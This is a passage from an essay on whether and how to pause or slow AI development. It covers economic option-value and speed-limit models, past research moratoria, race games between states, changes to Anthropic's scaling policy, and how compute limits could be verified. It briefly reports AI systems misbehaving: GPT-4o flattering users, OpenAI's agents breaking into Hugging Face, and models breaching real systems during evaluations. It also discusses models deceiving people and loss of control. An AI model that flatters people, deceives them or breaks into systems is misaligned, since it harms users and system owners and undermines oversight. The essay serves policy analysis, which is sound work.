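A more serious weakness is that in the slower-growing case, the estimated chance of harm falls from 20 to 9 per cent over the first 18 years, when nobody is using the technology. That fall would have to come from research done without any users to observe. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They also acknowledge that people might learn more from early use, or that early use might increase the risk, and leave both possibilities to later work.

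### If learning requires use

The economist Joshua Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that more is learned by deploying. Laboratory testing works well for medicines and building materials, which behave much the same in a test as in use, but less well when the effects depend on how people respond. Generative AI might discourage pupils at first by making their work harder to assess, and later help them through personal tuition. A short trial would find the first effect and miss the second. The journal's plain summary, Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, concludes that a pause makes sense only if people can use it to learn about the harms, or if they are already very worried.

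Gans's model has two periods. In the first, society chooses a level of adoption *x* between 0 and 1. Each unit of adoption brings a gain *b*. With probability *μ* the technology is harmful, and then each unit also does harm *d*, which is greater than *b*. If the technology is harmful, the chance that society finds out by the end of the first period is also *x*. Society then chooses a level for the second period, whose gains and harms count a fraction *δ* as much as those in the first.

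If adoption is reversible, society can drop the technology as soon as it discovers harm. Full adoption in the first period has an expected value of

(*b* − *μd*) + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*

The first term is the result of using the technology without knowing whether it is harmful. The second is the gain from continuing if it turns out to be harmless. The total is positive if *μ* is less than (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*). With *b* = 1, *d* = 3 and *δ* = 0.9, that limit is 49 per cent. Without any learning, society should adopt only if *μ* is below *b*/*d*, or 33 per cent. Between the two limits, it should accept an expected loss at first in order to find out. If *μ* is 40 per cent, it expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.54 in the second. (The 2024 manuscript of Gans's article prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would put the limit at 90 per cent, but its payoffs lead to the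 formula above.)

If adoption is irreversible, society can add users in the second period but cannot remove any. The expected value of starting at level *x* and then adopting fully unless harm appears is

*V*(*x*) = (*x* + *δ*)(*b* − *μd*) + *δμ*(*d* − *b*)*x*(1 − *x*)

The first part is what society would expect if it learned nothing. The second part is the benefit of learning. With probability *μx* society discovers harm and keeps the technology away from the remaining 1 − *x*, which saves *d* − *b* for each unit. This benefit is small when few people use the technology, because they are unlikely to discover the harm. It is also small when nearly everyone does, because there is hardly anyone left to protect. Setting the slope of *V* to zero gives the best starting level,

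*x* = 1/2 + (*b* − *μd*) / (2*δμ*(*d* − *b*))

or full adoption if the formula gives more than 1. When *μd* is greater than *b*, society expects to lose on the technology unless it learns something, so it should also compare *V* at this level with zero, the value of never starting. With the same numbers as before, the best first-period levels are:

| Chance that the technology is harmful | With no learning | Learning by deploying, reversible | Learning by deploying, irreversible |
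|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | full | full | full |
| 30 per cent | full | full | 59 per cent |
| 35 per cent | none | full | 46 per cent |
| 40 per cent | none | full | none |
| 50 per cent | none | none | none |

If the chance of harm is 30 per cent, starting at 59 per cent adoption is worth 0.28, compared with 0.19 for adopting fully at once. If the chance is 40 per cent, the best starting level would be 36 per cent, but use would lose 0.25 and learning would save only 0.17, so society should not start. Starting stops being worthwhile when the chance of harm reaches about 37 per cent.

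Learning by deploying is therefore a reason to move faster mainly when deployment can be reversed. When it cannot, the prospect of learning makes an optimistic society more cautious and a slightly pessimistic one bolder. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model too flattering, fits the reversible case well, because wide use quickly revealed a fault that tests had missed and the company could restore the old version. A model with downloadable weights would be closer to the last column.

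Gans expects AI to be hard to reverse. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024), a newspaper-style essay, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while people can still limit the damage. That is sensible advice, but it does not follow from the manuscript's model, in which the best irreversible starting levels are large. It would follow if small-scale use taught people a great deal.

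### How much a little use can teach

Fisher and Hanemann pointed out in 1985 that the case for development depends on how much development is needed to produce the information. A critic they were answering had assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything. Gans assumes that the chance of discovery rises in proportion to use. In many trials the first users provide the most information, as in the limited trials that Guerreiro and colleagues propose for regulators.

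Suppose the chance of discovering harm is the square root of *x*, so a tenth of full use gives a 32 per cent chance instead of 10 per cent. In the irreversible case, with a 30 per cent risk, the best starting level falls from 59 to 41 per cent, because society can learn from fewer users. With a 40 per cent risk, it rises from zero to 24 per cent, so a technology that society should have rejected becomes worth trying, even though its benefits and dangers are the same.

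Other harms would favor the opposite decision. If a failure appears only when a thousand copies of a model can communicate, deploying the first hundred reveals almost nothing about it, and a small trial has drawbacks without the benefit. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, makes a similar point about companies adopting AI for their own use. A pilot is better than waiting only if its lessons transfer to the full system and are worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari is an investor, and the paper counts only the company's own gains, but the same condition applies to a regulator's trial.

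Gans's model also assumes a single decision-maker. In practice, one country can learn from harms that appear in another, so each has a reason to let its neighbours go first. If learning requires use, this waiting produces less learning than the countries would choose jointly.

### How good research has to be

Waiting can be compared with deploying in Gans's model by letting society hold back in the first period while researchers look for harm. Let *λ* now be the probability that they find it by the end of the period, if it exists. If they find nothing, society adopts the technology fully in the second period. The expected value of waiting is then *δ*(*b* − *μd* + *μλ*(*d* − *b*)). With the same numbers, and discovery again proportional to use, waiting is the better choice if researchers would succeed more often than this:

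| Chance that the technology is harmful | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | never better | 35 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 72 per cent | 25 per cent |

If society can reverse a deployment and the risk of harm is 30 per cent, deploying is better than waiting, even for research that never misses a harm. Waiting would forgo a whole period of benefits, while deploying would let society keep those benefits and still find out whether the technology is harmful. If society cannot reverse the deployment, fairly weak research is enough to justify a delay. At a risk of 40 per cent, society would otherwise never adopt the technology, so waiting is worthwhile if the research has more than a one-in-four chance of finding a harm that exists, because it could lead society to adopt a useful technology.

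This is the strongest economic argument for halting something irreversible, and it holds even if the technology is probably safe. But it requires that researchers have some chance of finding the harm without wide use. If they have none, the OECD chapter's point applies and delay gains nothing.

For AI, the quality of the research depends partly on what a halt covers. If a company trains a model and then holds it back, researchers can study it directly, including its behavior in simulated work. If the halt comes before training, they can study only weaker models and theory. Belrose's objection to a pause was in effect that *λ* is very low without access to stronger models, while Yudkowsky and Soares think that access to a strong enough model could be fatal.

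### When the warning comes with the loss

In all these calculations, discovering harm is useful because it can still help protect people. In the strong form of the one-way-bridge dilemma, the first serious failure leaves nobody to protect, so Gans's benefit of learning disappears.

If a failure gives no earlier sign, reaching full use in small steps carries the same total chance of disaster as going all the way at once. Suppose developers plan to reach full use in ten steps and stop if anything goes wrong. If the technology is dangerous, the disaster happens at one of those steps, and stopping afterwards saves nothing. Developers do learn something from surviving a step, and they can choose to stay at a level they have survived. But they can learn that a step was dangerous only by taking it.

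The decision therefore depends on what people believe beforehand and what they can learn by waiting. In the earlier example, a technology worth 1 unit, with a 5 per cent chance of an unrecoverable loss of 100, had an expected value of −4.05 if people deployed it at once. If researchers would find the danger with probability *λ*, and people deploy only when they find none, the expected value is 0.95 − 5(1 − *λ*), ignoring the cost of the delay, which is positive only if *λ* is above 81 per cent. In the recoverable examples, research with a 25 to 35 per cent chance of success was enough to justify waiting. Here, with research of that quality, deployment is not justified now or later, and the right choice is to keep waiting for better methods or to give the technology up.

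Milder failures could change this if they came first and gave a usable warning. The models do not show whether they would, because each is built on an assumption about whether a warning arrives in time.

Learning from survival is even harder when harm is delayed. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, study a situation in which reaching an untried level may trigger a catastrophe that arrives only after a random interval, so one may already be on its way because of past steps. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the latest step was dangerous, and that a dangerous step takes ten years on average to cause harm. The chance falls only to about 18 per cent after one quiet year, and to about 8 per cent after ten. A developer that doubled the size of its models every year would take several more steps before it had learned much about the first.

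Liski and Salanié find that it can be best to stop experimenting and resume later. A pause can be useful even without new research, because time spent at the current level can reveal whether the steps already taken were safe. But a pause cannot prevent a delayed catastrophe that those steps have already triggered. If that catastrophe is unrecoverable, the pause only lets survivors learn whether they may continue.

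### Speed limits

In practice people learn both by deploying and by waiting, usually at the same time. The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both in *Technology Speed Limits*. In each period, a company chooses how far to scale a technology, and it can never scale back. Both scaling up and spending time at a fixed scale produce information. The two can depend on each other. For instance, a side effect may become visible only after enough people have used the technology for long enough, so new evidence may change the meaning of earlier results.

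The regulator does not fully know what the company knows or wants, so it has to choose a policy that works tolerably well whatever those are. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may scale in each period. The cap rises when the evidence is reassuring and stays where it is when the evidence is bad. The company may scale as fast as it likes below the cap without paying a tax.

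In the irreversible version of Gans's example, suppose the chance of harm is 30 per cent and researchers study the question while people use the technology. If the researchers have no chance of finding an existing harm on their own, the first-period cap should be 59 per cent of full use. If they have a 20 per cent chance, the cap should be 49 per cent, and if they have a 50 per cent chance, it should be 19 per cent. If their chance is above about 59 per cent, nobody should use the technology in the first period. If no harm appears by the second period, the regulator removes the cap. If harm does appear, the cap stays at the level already reached, because use cannot be reversed.

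Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems. The first is that, under the model's assumptions, no policy guarantees society a better result than the speed limit does, however the company learns and whatever its preferences. This is because the company might know nothing that the regulator does not know. In that case, no policy could do better than the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The speed limit is set along that path, and a company subject to it can depart from the path only by going slower.

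A company slows down because it has private bad news or wants to wait for more information. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the company either gains more than society from success or suffers less from failure, so it is less cautious than society. If even this company prefers to hold back, society has at least as much reason to want it to. The regulator therefore doesn't need to find out why the company slowed down.

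The second theorem concerns whether a regulator will keep to its policy. Governments often have reason to change rules they have announced, and companies that expect this may change their behavior to influence the next version. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if, at every later point, no replacement would do at least as well in every case and better in some. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that gives the best guarantee. This is useful for AI because no government can bind the next one. But the regulator in the model cares only about society's interest, so the result does not show that politicians would resist pressure to raise a cap.

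*Technology Speed Limits* extends the same economists' *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), in which companies learn only by deploying and the best policy combines a fixed tax with a hard limit on quantity. The newer result agrees with Guerreiro and colleagues' finding that a regulator who cannot tell how optimistic a developer is should limit how much the developer deploys instead of relying on a flat tax.

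The theorems rely on strong assumptions. The technology must be either good at every scale or bad at every scale, and a bad one must do more harm the further it is scaled. This excludes a technology that is useful up to a certain level and disastrous beyond it, which is the kind Yudkowsky and Soares fear. The theorems also assume there is only one company, so slowing it down never lets a less careful rival overtake it. They assume the company never knows less than the regulator, which is probably true of AI developers today but might stop being true if governments tested models across several companies. Finally, they assume the regulator can see how far the company has scaled and stop it at the cap.

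Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider the case where slowing down gives people time to make the technology safer, for example through safety research or new laws. In that version, a bad technology can become a good one, but at a lower rate at larger scales because harms there are harder to repair. A speed limit is still the best policy, and the best cap accounts for the extra value of having more time.

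Koh and Sanguanmoo judge in hindsight that the 2023 call to pause training above GPT-4 "seems premature", because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. The current version of their article is dated 2 June 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That break-in was recoverable, so it does not refute them. But a good outcome does not show that the risk was small to begin with, since a technology with a 30 per cent chance of causing harm turns out harmless seven times in ten.

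### What the models need to be told

These models calculate what to do for a given probability of harm, *μ*, but cannot estimate that probability. In the irreversible example, raising *μ* from 30 to 40 per cent changes the result from adoption by most of the economy to no adoption. The strong form is even more sensitive. With a gain of 1 unit and a possible loss of 100, immediate deployment is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below about 1 per cent, so someone who puts it at 0.5 per cent and someone who puts it at 5 per cent will reach opposite conclusions from the same model.

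Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20 per cent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, which was about 10 per cent, to allow for lesser harms. They call the uncertainty about the values in their model "huge". Reactor designers could build up an estimate from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have no equivalent list of parts whose failures would add up to a catastrophe.

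The value of *λ*, the chance that research would find an existing danger, is almost as hard to estimate. Researchers could plant faults in a model, ask a separate team to look for them and count how many it finds. This would measure how well the team finds the kinds of faults that somebody thought to plant. But there is no count of the dangers that research has missed and nobody has imagined.

The models also assume that people recognise harm when it appears. In Gans's version, a signal of harm is never wrong, so society acts on it at once. Real evidence is often disputed. A fall in school results might come from AI, a change in the exams or something else, and companies that profit from the technology will argue for the other explanations. If settling the dispute takes five years, the users added in the meantime make the technology harder to give up.

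The choice of *d* depends on values as well as facts. Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage in lost output, and they treat a small chance of a very large loss as no worse than a guaranteed loss of the same expected size. They acknowledge that risk aversion would change the results substantially. Gans leaves out the possibility that AI will concentrate economic and political power, because it is unclear how anyone could learn about that from trials or in a laboratory.

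Some evidence suggests that these inputs matter more than option value itself. The OECD chapter reports a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the basic valuations right, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of only 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, the cost of committing before learning more came to over 75 per cent of what people said they would pay for improvements. The two studies measured different things, and neither concerned a technology that could cause a catastrophe. The chapter also cites an argument from 2000 that postponing genetically modified crops in Europe had a positive option value, but does not give its size.

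Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where a speed limit should be, who should set it and how to monitor and enforce it. The answers affect the calculated value of waiting as well as the politics. If one developer stops and its rivals continue, society still bears most of the risk, and the developer that stopped loses the chance to learn from its own system. Every example above assumes that when society decides to hold back, everyone does.

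## Do halts hold, and what is learned during them?

A decision to hold back often binds only some of the people who could go ahead. Past halts differ in who stopped, who carried on, what people learned meanwhile and what ended the halt.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species, and to copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working with genes from a virus that could cause tumours. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how a colleague, Robert Pollack, warned that the genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut as well as in laboratories. Berg could not be certain his staff were safe, so he held off.

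In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium. The conference met seven months later at Asilomar in California, with about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists.

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalled that the scientists at Asilomar had few data. Over some outspoken objections, they decided that most of the research should resume under strict rules. Their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) recommended containment in proportion to the estimated risk, which would start strict and change as evidence came in. It set out four levels, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to airlocks and compulsory showers. The scientists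 kept the halt in place for the most dangerous work, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

The scientists at Asilomar also planned to use bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. In July 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules requiring riskier experiments to use strains of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so spilling that much would leave about ten survivors. Spilling 10 litres would leave about 100,000, which helps to explain why the scientists also deferred experiments with more than 10 litres of culture if the product might be harmful.

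During the moratorium, researchers learned more about how to contain the danger than about how large it was. The *Summary Statement* listed basic unanswered questions, such as whether laboratory bacteria survive in the wild and whether foreign DNA would help them survive. Most of the reassuring evidence came afterwards, from experiments under the new rules, which showed within a few years that the dangers were minimal. The NIH could then relax the rules because they included a procedure for amendment. By 2004, Berg wrote, scientists had done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. People who had thought the moratorium unnecessary were right that the risk was small, but they could not have proved it in 1974.

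The moratorium held partly because the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money. Berg doubted that the same approach would work for later disputes. The researchers had raised the alarm and settled the matter before a permanent opposition formed, whereas later controversies more often involved economic self-interest or religious conflict. Commercial interests were present even in this case, since Stanford was seeking a patent on the technique during the moratorium, and Genentech, the first company to exploit it, opened in 1976.

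### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Supporters say it shows which wild strains to watch for. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic. In October 2014, after US government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked researchers already doing such work to pause.

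The government asked an advisory board to recommend permanent rules and commissioned a risk assessment from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. The firm mostly compared altered viruses with the wild strains they came from, because records of laboratory accidents were too poor to estimate the absolute risk reliably. In 2016 the board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. Funding resumed in December 2017, when the health department adopted rules requiring a panel to review such projects before they could be funded.

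The pause applied only to federal money, so laboratories with other funding could continue, in the United States and abroad. Officials also made exceptions for 10 of the 21 projects first affected. In 2016 they decided that the pause did not cover a partly American-funded project on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. That decision became controversial after the pandemic began in Wuhan, although the viruses known to have been in the project were too distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19 to be its source. Critics still argue that the pause covered the work. Officials can therefore weaken a halt without lifting it, by reading its terms narrowly.

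The panel reviewed only a handful of projects under the new rules, and in 2023 the advisory board recommended that the rules cover more kinds of research. A stricter policy was about to take effect in May 2025 when President Trump ordered a second suspension of federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research". He told officials to write a replacement policy within 120 days. The order set a condition for ending the halt but did not commission another study of the risks.

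### Outdoor climate-engineering experiments

Researchers at Harvard University planned the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) to study how reflective particles behave about 20 kilometres above the ground. A balloon would release up to 2 kilograms of mineral dust, then fly back through the plume to measure it. That is about a ten-billionth of the weight of the sulphur dioxide from Mount Pinatubo, so the experiment could have taught researchers about chemistry but not about climate effects.

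In 2021 the team wanted to test its balloon in northern Sweden without releasing any particles. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected. The project's own advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had consulted the Swedish public. No flight followed, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

Others went ahead with outdoor work on cooling the climate. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico and sold "cooling credits" to customers. When Mexico said it would ban such experiments, the company launched from the United States instead. In April 2024 a team led by the University of Washington sprayed sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, until the city stopped it. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency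 announced about £57 million for research in the field, including small outdoor experiments.

The Harvard team had published its plans and set up a committee that could object to them, while Make Sunsets launched first and sought publicity afterwards. An informal halt works best on people who already listen to objections, so those still working on the technology may be the ones who do not.

### Whether a task and an end condition helped

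| Halt | Who stopped | What ended it | What people learned meanwhile | Who carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | All researchers, for certain experiments | A conference that agreed on rules | How to match containment to the estimated risk | Nobody known |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Researchers with US federal money | New review rules | Which experiments most needed review | Ten exempted projects, and laboratories with other funding |
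| SCoPEx, 2021–24 | One team | The team gave up | Almost nothing about the particles | A start-up and other research groups |

The recombinant DNA and gain-of-function halts each came with a research task, a body responsible for it and a decision at the end, and both led to rules under which work resumed. The SCoPEx experiment was postponed until the public had been consulted, but nobody had to carry out the consultation by a set date, and the postponement became a cancellation. These three cases cannot prove that the research task made the difference, because the biologists also had a powerful funder and far more people who wanted the research to resume.

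The task did not lead other people to halt, and it produced little direct evidence about the danger. At Asilomar that evidence came later, from contained experiments whose failures would probably have been recoverable. A halt on superintelligence could not end the same way if a failure in even the first contained experiment might be unrecoverable.

### Why competitors continue

A laboratory that stopped recombinant DNA work in 1974 risked losing a discovery to a rival. AI developers that pause risk losing their market, and governments fear losing military power. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the choice to pause as a game between two states that can each either race towards superintelligence or pause.

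Suppose the two states are equally matched. A state that wins safely gets 1 and the loser gets 0. If both race or neither does, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 68 per cent. But a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which harms both states equally. The table uses the formula in Roussel and colleagues' model to show a state's average payoff, depending on how bad it thinks losing control would be.

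| Harm from losing control, if a safe win is worth 1 | Both pause | It races, the rival pauses | It pauses, the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 | −0.03 |

If losing control does 0.5 units of harm, racing is better for each state whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 0.35, although they would each get 0.50 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is 1, each state does best by doing the same as its rival, so a joint pause can last, but only while each trusts the other. If the harm is 3, each should pause even if the other races. The first case changes to the second at a harm of about 0.76, and the second to the third at about 2.2.

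Unequal rivals behave differently. Suppose the leader would win 80 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, and losing control does 1 unit of harm. The leader should then pause whatever its rival does, while the weaker state should race, because pausing gives it little chance of winning. The weaker state will pause alongside the leader only if it thinks the harm is at least 1.8 units. In this model, the weaker state becomes less willing to pause as the gap widens, for example because chips are withheld from it. A government could still favour withholding chips to lower the weaker state's chance of winning a race, but not to obtain a joint pause.

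Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests and that rising concern about AI makes one more likely. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The argument shows that a race is not inevitable, but the model's assumptions favor a pause. Pausing removes all the danger, and one of the states eventually builds a safe superintelligence anyway. The model also has only two players who choose once, and the researchers expect that more players would make a joint pause harder. The outcome also depends on how much harm each government believes losing control would do, and public surveys are weak evidence of that.

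### Anthropic's changed commitment

Companies face a similar choice, and it led Anthropic to change its policy. In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a scaling gate. The policy said it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026.

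When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it wrote that the policy's thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and the company thought it might be impossible to meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND had judged in a report that security against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible.

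Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It turned many stronger safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, but does not promise to follow them alone.

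Williams and Freund, writing for the research group GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy was less firm than it looked. A footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without similar ones. The policy also discouraged the company from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so might bring a costly pause.

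On balance, Williams and Freund preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep, but they still saw a loss. A company that pauses gives a costly and therefore believable signal that it takes the danger seriously, which might push governments to act. If the company instead reports that the risk is unacceptable but that it will proceed, governments can ignore it much more easily. Other developers may also copy the weaker promise without the new reports. Williams and Freund argued that if no company can stop alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for laws that bind everyone.

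The criticism about laws is the strongest, and Anthropic partly answered it later in the year, when its chief executive proposed legislation. The long laboratory trial is also relevant to whether waiting helps people learn. While developers keep building, stronger models overtake the ones in a careful study before it is published. A joint halt would let researchers finish such studies before the results were out of date.

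### The calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). They wanted "the option to buy time", not an immediate halt.

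The company heads followed on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of agents like the one in July, but more capable, could cause catastrophic damage. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

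Amodei thought the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument gives the slowdown a research task, which the 2023 letter lacked, but no end condition. He stressed that companies would keep training models during the slowdown.

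Under his plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on limits, and governments would then seek an agreement with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed laws with the same aims, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, but called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first, the benefits of the technology, and his belief that developers can build it safely.

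Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Amodei should say whether he would want a pause that included everyone. If he would, the disagreement is about enforcement; otherwise, competition is not his main reason for continuing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares while it proposed the rules. That is a good reason for someone else to write the rules, but it does not show that the danger is unreal.

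### The positions of governments

The US government has chosen voluntary measures. According to *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express, Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" within days of Amodei's essay and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins". If he is right, the loser's payoff in the game above is zero, which makes a pause hardest to sustain. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

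China rejected Amodei's call to slow down AI. Its foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his essay had also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them. The proposal would therefore have slowed China more than the United States, so Beijing's reply is weak evidence of whether it would accept equal limits. The two countries have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

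On 9 November France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers that signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to disclose known risks, let independent experts evaluate their models and set up ways to shut the models down. They did not promise to shut a model down in any stated circumstances. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The United States and China did not sign, so the Paris Call cannot yet support a joint halt.

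### What a joint halt would have to verify

Each side would need to know where the other's large computing clusters are and what they are doing. The size of a cluster determines how hard it is to hide and how quickly it could break the rules. Suppose each H100 chip carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the MIRI draft treaty's ban begins, would take this long:

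| Chips in the cluster | Power needed | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours |

Governments can find the largest clusters with satellite images and electricity records. But a banned run on one could finish between two monthly inspections, so inspectors would need continuous monitoring. A cluster of 1,000 chips could fit in an ordinary commercial building, and its owner would need only a month to finish a banned run. Better algorithms would shorten these times.

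The New Indian Express compares the problem with nuclear arms control. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance, and later treaties limited missiles that satellites could count. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions, and no instrument measures how fast AI is improving itself.

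So governments could currently check a halt on building large data centres much better than a halt on training. Sales records help show where chips went, but smuggling and remote access make them incomplete. Checking training requires people or devices on site. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and OpenAI has promised to, but Mowshowitz reports that neither has given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. American and Chinese companies would be even more reluctant to admit inspectors from each other's countries.

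Monitoring devices could reveal less than a human inspector would. A device might record how much computing a cluster does and how its chips communicate, without copying the model. Engineers have proposed such devices, but no country has used them to verify an agreement with a rival that might tamper with them.

### When only some developers stop

Suppose a careful developer is ahead and would have a 10 per cent chance of causing an unrecoverable failure, while its less careful rival would have a 20 per cent chance. If the careful developer stops and the rival continues, the risk doubles for everyone, including the people who stopped. The careful developer also loses its best models for safety research, its influence over industry standards and the money that pays for both. This is the strongest argument against stopping alone, and it does not assume that the danger is small.

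Its weak point is the gap between the two risks. In the example, stopping lowers the total risk only if the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to stop too. If the careful developer's own risk were 18 per cent, a likelihood of just over 10 per cent would be enough. Every developer has reason to think itself the careful one, and no test can yet measure either risk. Anthropic's models also breached real systems during evaluations in 2026, though less seriously than OpenAI's.

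A leader that stops may slow its rivals as well, because some of them train on its models' answers, copy its published methods or raise money by promising to catch up with it. The delay gives researchers and governments time, and the risk may fall during it. But a rival that already has enough chips and ideas of its own could keep going, and the leader would lose its advantage.

Developers can reduce this problem by making a halt conditional. A company could announce that it will stop at a stated level of capability if named rivals accept the same limit and the same inspectors. If the rivals refused, the company would lose nothing, and they could no longer justify continuing by citing its refusal to stop. The offer would matter only if inspectors could detect a breach before the violator gained a decisive lead. Inspectors can do this today for the construction of large computing clusters,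 but not for what happens inside them.
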